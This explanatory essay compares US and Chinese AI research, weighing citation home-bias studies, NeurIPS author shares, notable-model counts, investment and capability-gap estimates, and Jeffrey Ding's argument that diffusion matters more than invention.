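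In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) measured home bias in citations across the sciences, using 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021. They calculated each country's bias by taking the share of its citations that came from within the country and subtracting its share of the world's papers. China had the largest home bias of any major country, at 42.3 percentage points, compared with 15.9 for the United States. It also had the largest in 18 of 20 fields, including computer science. When Qiu and colleagues discounted the excess home citations, China fell from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

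Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, analyzed more than 44 million publications and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They randomly shuffled the citation links between papers, keeping the year of each citing and cited paper and the number of citations each paper gave and received. Chinese papers cited each other more often than the shuffled network predicted, but the ratio of actual to predicted citations was fairly low among the five countries compared, and it was falling.

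The two teams disagree partly because one subtracts and the other divides. Applying both methods to Qiu and colleagues' figures gives:

| | Citations from home | Share of world papers | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | 15.5 |

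China's home bias is the clear outlier when measured by subtraction, but India and Iran have higher ratios, although China's is still twice the American one. The ratio is also flawed, because its maximum falls as a country's share of the world's papers grows. A country with 2% of the papers could reach a ratio of 50, but one with half of them could not exceed 2. This falling maximum may explain some of the decline that Deng and colleagues found.

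China's output grew so fast that most citations to its papers probably date from years when its share of world output was well above the 14.9% average. Using one average for two decades also makes the home share look more excessive than it was. Deng and colleagues avoided this by holding the years fixed. Qiu and colleagues split their data into four periods in a further analysis, and China's home bias still stood out.

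Neither method can show whether the extra home citations are deserved. Deng and colleagues pointed out that when a country leads a field, much of the best work to cite is its own. Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on the same topic as the cited paper. This suggests that researchers make some home citations out of courtesy or calculation. Both studies cover science as a whole and rely on journals.

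*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) traced citations and joint papers between countries, using almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. It compared the number of these links with the number expected from each country's overall activity. China and the United States cited and worked with each other less than expected, and the shortfall grew after 2000 even as the raw numbers rose. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. India, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Poland moved closer to China and away from the United States, while France, Japan and Canada moved closer to both.

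Foreign citations are also a biased measure of merit. According to earlier research cited by Deng and colleagues, American scientists cited Chinese papers less than papers of similar quality from other countries, and every country tended to over-cite American work. Removing Chinese home citations would correct for home bias but not for these other biases. Home bias probably made China pass the United States in the top 10% earlier than it otherwise would have, but none of these studies measured how much earlier.

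### Breakthroughs and the people behind them

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had earlier set up Microsoft's and Google's outposts in China, agreed that China had momentum but told MIT Technology Review that "the time horizon is farther out". He said the United States still had the vast majority of the most influential scientists, judged by each person's citations. He asked whether deep learning would exist without Geoff Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI.

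Lee gave no date of his own. He was too sceptical about the most-cited 10% of papers, where China took the lead by about the time AI2 had forecast. His point about individuals had better support. According to a Chinese report cited in the *Nature* article that Scientific American reprinted, China had about 18,200 AI scientists and engineers at the end of 2017, second to roughly 29,000 in the United States. But it ranked only sixth in top researchers by h-index, which is high for people with many well-cited papers. Hinton is an awkward example of an American lead, however, because he worked in Canada.

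Best-paper awards supported both sides. Etzioni called the winning Chinese papers "the absolute cream of the crop", and they count against the stereotype that Chinese research was merely incremental. But AI2 had acknowledged that the United States won more of these awards, though it called the measure somewhat idiosyncratic because it depends on trends in each field.

In August 2019, Zheng Nanning, who directed an AI institute at Xi'an Jiaotong University, expected China to need 5–10 years to match American and British innovation in fundamental theories and algorithms. He noted that researchers everywhere used TensorFlow and Caffe, American software for building neural networks, while developers used Baidu's equivalent, PaddlePaddle, mostly to make products quickly. China also lacked expertise in designing advanced chips. Kristin Shi-Kupfer, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in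 Berlin, thought China's growth in AI might reach a limit without research that led to real breakthroughs.

The topics of the top papers partly supported these doubts. CSET grouped papers by subject and found that China had a disproportionate share of the leading work on computer vision and on applications in surveillance and industry. The United States had a disproportionate share of the leading work on AI ethics and safety and on new methods for deep learning, including transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Two countries with equal numbers of highly cited papers could therefore have made very different contributions. But some vision research, such as Microsoft's ResNet, was a fundamental advance. CSET's comparison also ended with papers from 2019, and by ASPI's count China has since built a large lead in highly cited machine learning papers.

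Deng and colleagues tried to measure originality more directly, again across all the sciences. They took a paper and each older paper in its reference list, then looked at which of the two later researchers cited. The score for each pair is:

(a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite only the newer paper, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the older one. If the numbers are 60, 20 and 20, the score is 0.4. A high score means researchers have started to cite the newer paper instead of the older one. Since 2000, Chinese papers' scores have moved closer to those of Western papers. Later papers still displace Chinese work more readily than work from other major countries, though the gap is narrowing. Because the scores are based on citations, home bias may affect them too.

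A count of conference authors avoids that problem, because reviewers choose the papers before anyone has had much chance to cite them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, continues MacroPolo's earlier studies of authors at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. The new study covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers accepted in 2025.

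| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

China went from 19 percentage points behind to seven ahead in three years. Carnegie calls people "Chinese-educated" if their first degree is from China, and they made up 57% of all authors in 2025. Far more talent still moves from China to the United States than the other way, but more Chinese graduates now stay at home. Carnegie attributes this to both good jobs in China and American visa restrictions, the obstacle Etzioni warned about.

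These figures weaken the claim that China lacks elite researchers, but they do not fully address Lee's point, which was about the handful of people who redirect a field. NeurIPS accepts papers by tens of thousands of authors. Counting authors also favours countries whose papers have long author lists. Google had the most authors in 2022 and Peking University had the most in 2025, which may partly be because Google is publishing less. Stanford HAI, which counts AI researchers and developers more broadly, found that the United States still has more of them than any other country, although the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

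### Papers and working systems

Etzioni feared that if the United States lost first place in research, the next great technology company would not be American. He asked MIT Technology Review whether "the next Google" would be American or Chinese. So far, China's lead in papers has not given it a lead in AI systems.

Stanford HAI compares how many notable models the two countries produce, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. A model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, is historically important or is highly cited, among other criteria. The April 2026 report counted 50 notable American models from 2025 and 30 Chinese ones. The later web page for Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) gives 59 and 35, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list. In both versions, the American count is about two-thirds higher than the Chinese one. But people select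 the models, and a count gives a minor success the same weight as a landmark system.

Companies made 87 of the 95 models in the April count (91.6%), and universities alone made one. Building such models takes money and computing power, which citation counts do not measure. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Lynch (2026) in *Inside the AI Index*. She cautions that this understates China's spending, because its government also invests through state funds.

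The leading companies have also become more secretive. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models. On an index of how openly AI companies describe their models, the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year.

Companies that keep their best work private drop out of the citation rankings. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, Stanford HAI counted 19 from industry in 2022 and six in 2024. Google alone appeared on seven papers in 2024, so the count of six evidently leaves out joint work with universities. Most of the leading private laboratories are American, so secrecy probably makes China's recent lead in papers look larger than its lead in research. But secrecy is a poor explanation for why China caught up in the first place,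 because China had passed the United States in the top 10% of most-cited papers by about 2019, and in 2020 developers still released the training code for about as many notable models as they kept closed.

Evaluators estimate the gap between the systems by asking how many months earlier an American model reached the level of a given Chinese one:

- Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its general capability index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.
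- CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.
- The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity skills. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

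The British estimate is the newest, but it covers only one kind of skill. The newest figure for general ability is CAISI's eight months. Epoch AI did not compare countries, but it put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026.

All these estimates came before or around the mid-July release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding. In a broader ranking of text answers, it finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. The Axios headline overstated China's progress. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Chinese models remained behind the American trend in cybersecurity, although CAISI based Kimi K3's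 cybersecurity score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead, which makes it sound smaller. Lynch put the top American model's lead at 2.7% in March 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. A lead of 3% and a lag of several months can both be right if the best models take several months to improve by 3%.

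The lag in China's AI systems shows that a count of highly cited papers is a poor guide to which country has the most capable AI. Laboratories in both countries can read the same published papers, so a country can build good models from foreign ideas or supply ideas that others turn into better models. The lag therefore does not show that Chinese research is weak. It also does not refute the forecast, since Cady and Etzioni predicted only who would write the highly cited papers.

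### Invention and use

Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI at Oxford when the forecast appeared, thinks rankings of papers and models give invention too much weight. He argues that national power depends more on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, than on invention (Ding 2024; *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*; and a shorter essay, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, 2024). New inventions take a long time to raise productivity, and countries can adopt what others have invented. By one estimate he cites, over 90% of productivity improvements in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad.

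His main example is the Soviet Union. It launched the first satellite, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country. Many Western observers saw it as a rising technological giant. But one comparison across nine areas of technology ranked it best at pioneering innovations and worst at putting them to use. Its productivity growth also slowed in the 1970s.

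Ding saw the same weakness in China. Its businesses had been slow to take up industrial robots, smart sensors and factory software, and it ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to information technology, 67 places below the United States. For AI, he counted universities able to train ordinary engineers, including any that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. He found 29 in China and 159 in the United States in 2020–21. This measure also depends on papers, but it shows how widely AI expertise is spread across universities, whereas AI2's ranking could be the same whether a country's top papers came from five universities or five hundred.

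In EIG's December 2024 interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, Ding called it an illusion that China was poised to overtake the United States as an AI superpower and described China as "very much a fast follower". His argument is about long-term economic growth, though, and he told a US congressional commission that measures of innovation may rightly come first for other purposes, such as judging what science does for a country's prestige (Ding 2023, written testimony).

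More recent figures fit Ding's account of the two countries less well. China now installs more industrial robots than any other country, according to Lynch, but that total partly reflects the size of Chinese industry, and Ding was writing about rates of adoption. The United States ranks 24th in the use of generative AI, at 28.3% of the population, behind Singapore at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 54%. But personal use of chatbots is a rough guide to the use of AI in factories and offices, where Ding expects the economic gains to occur.
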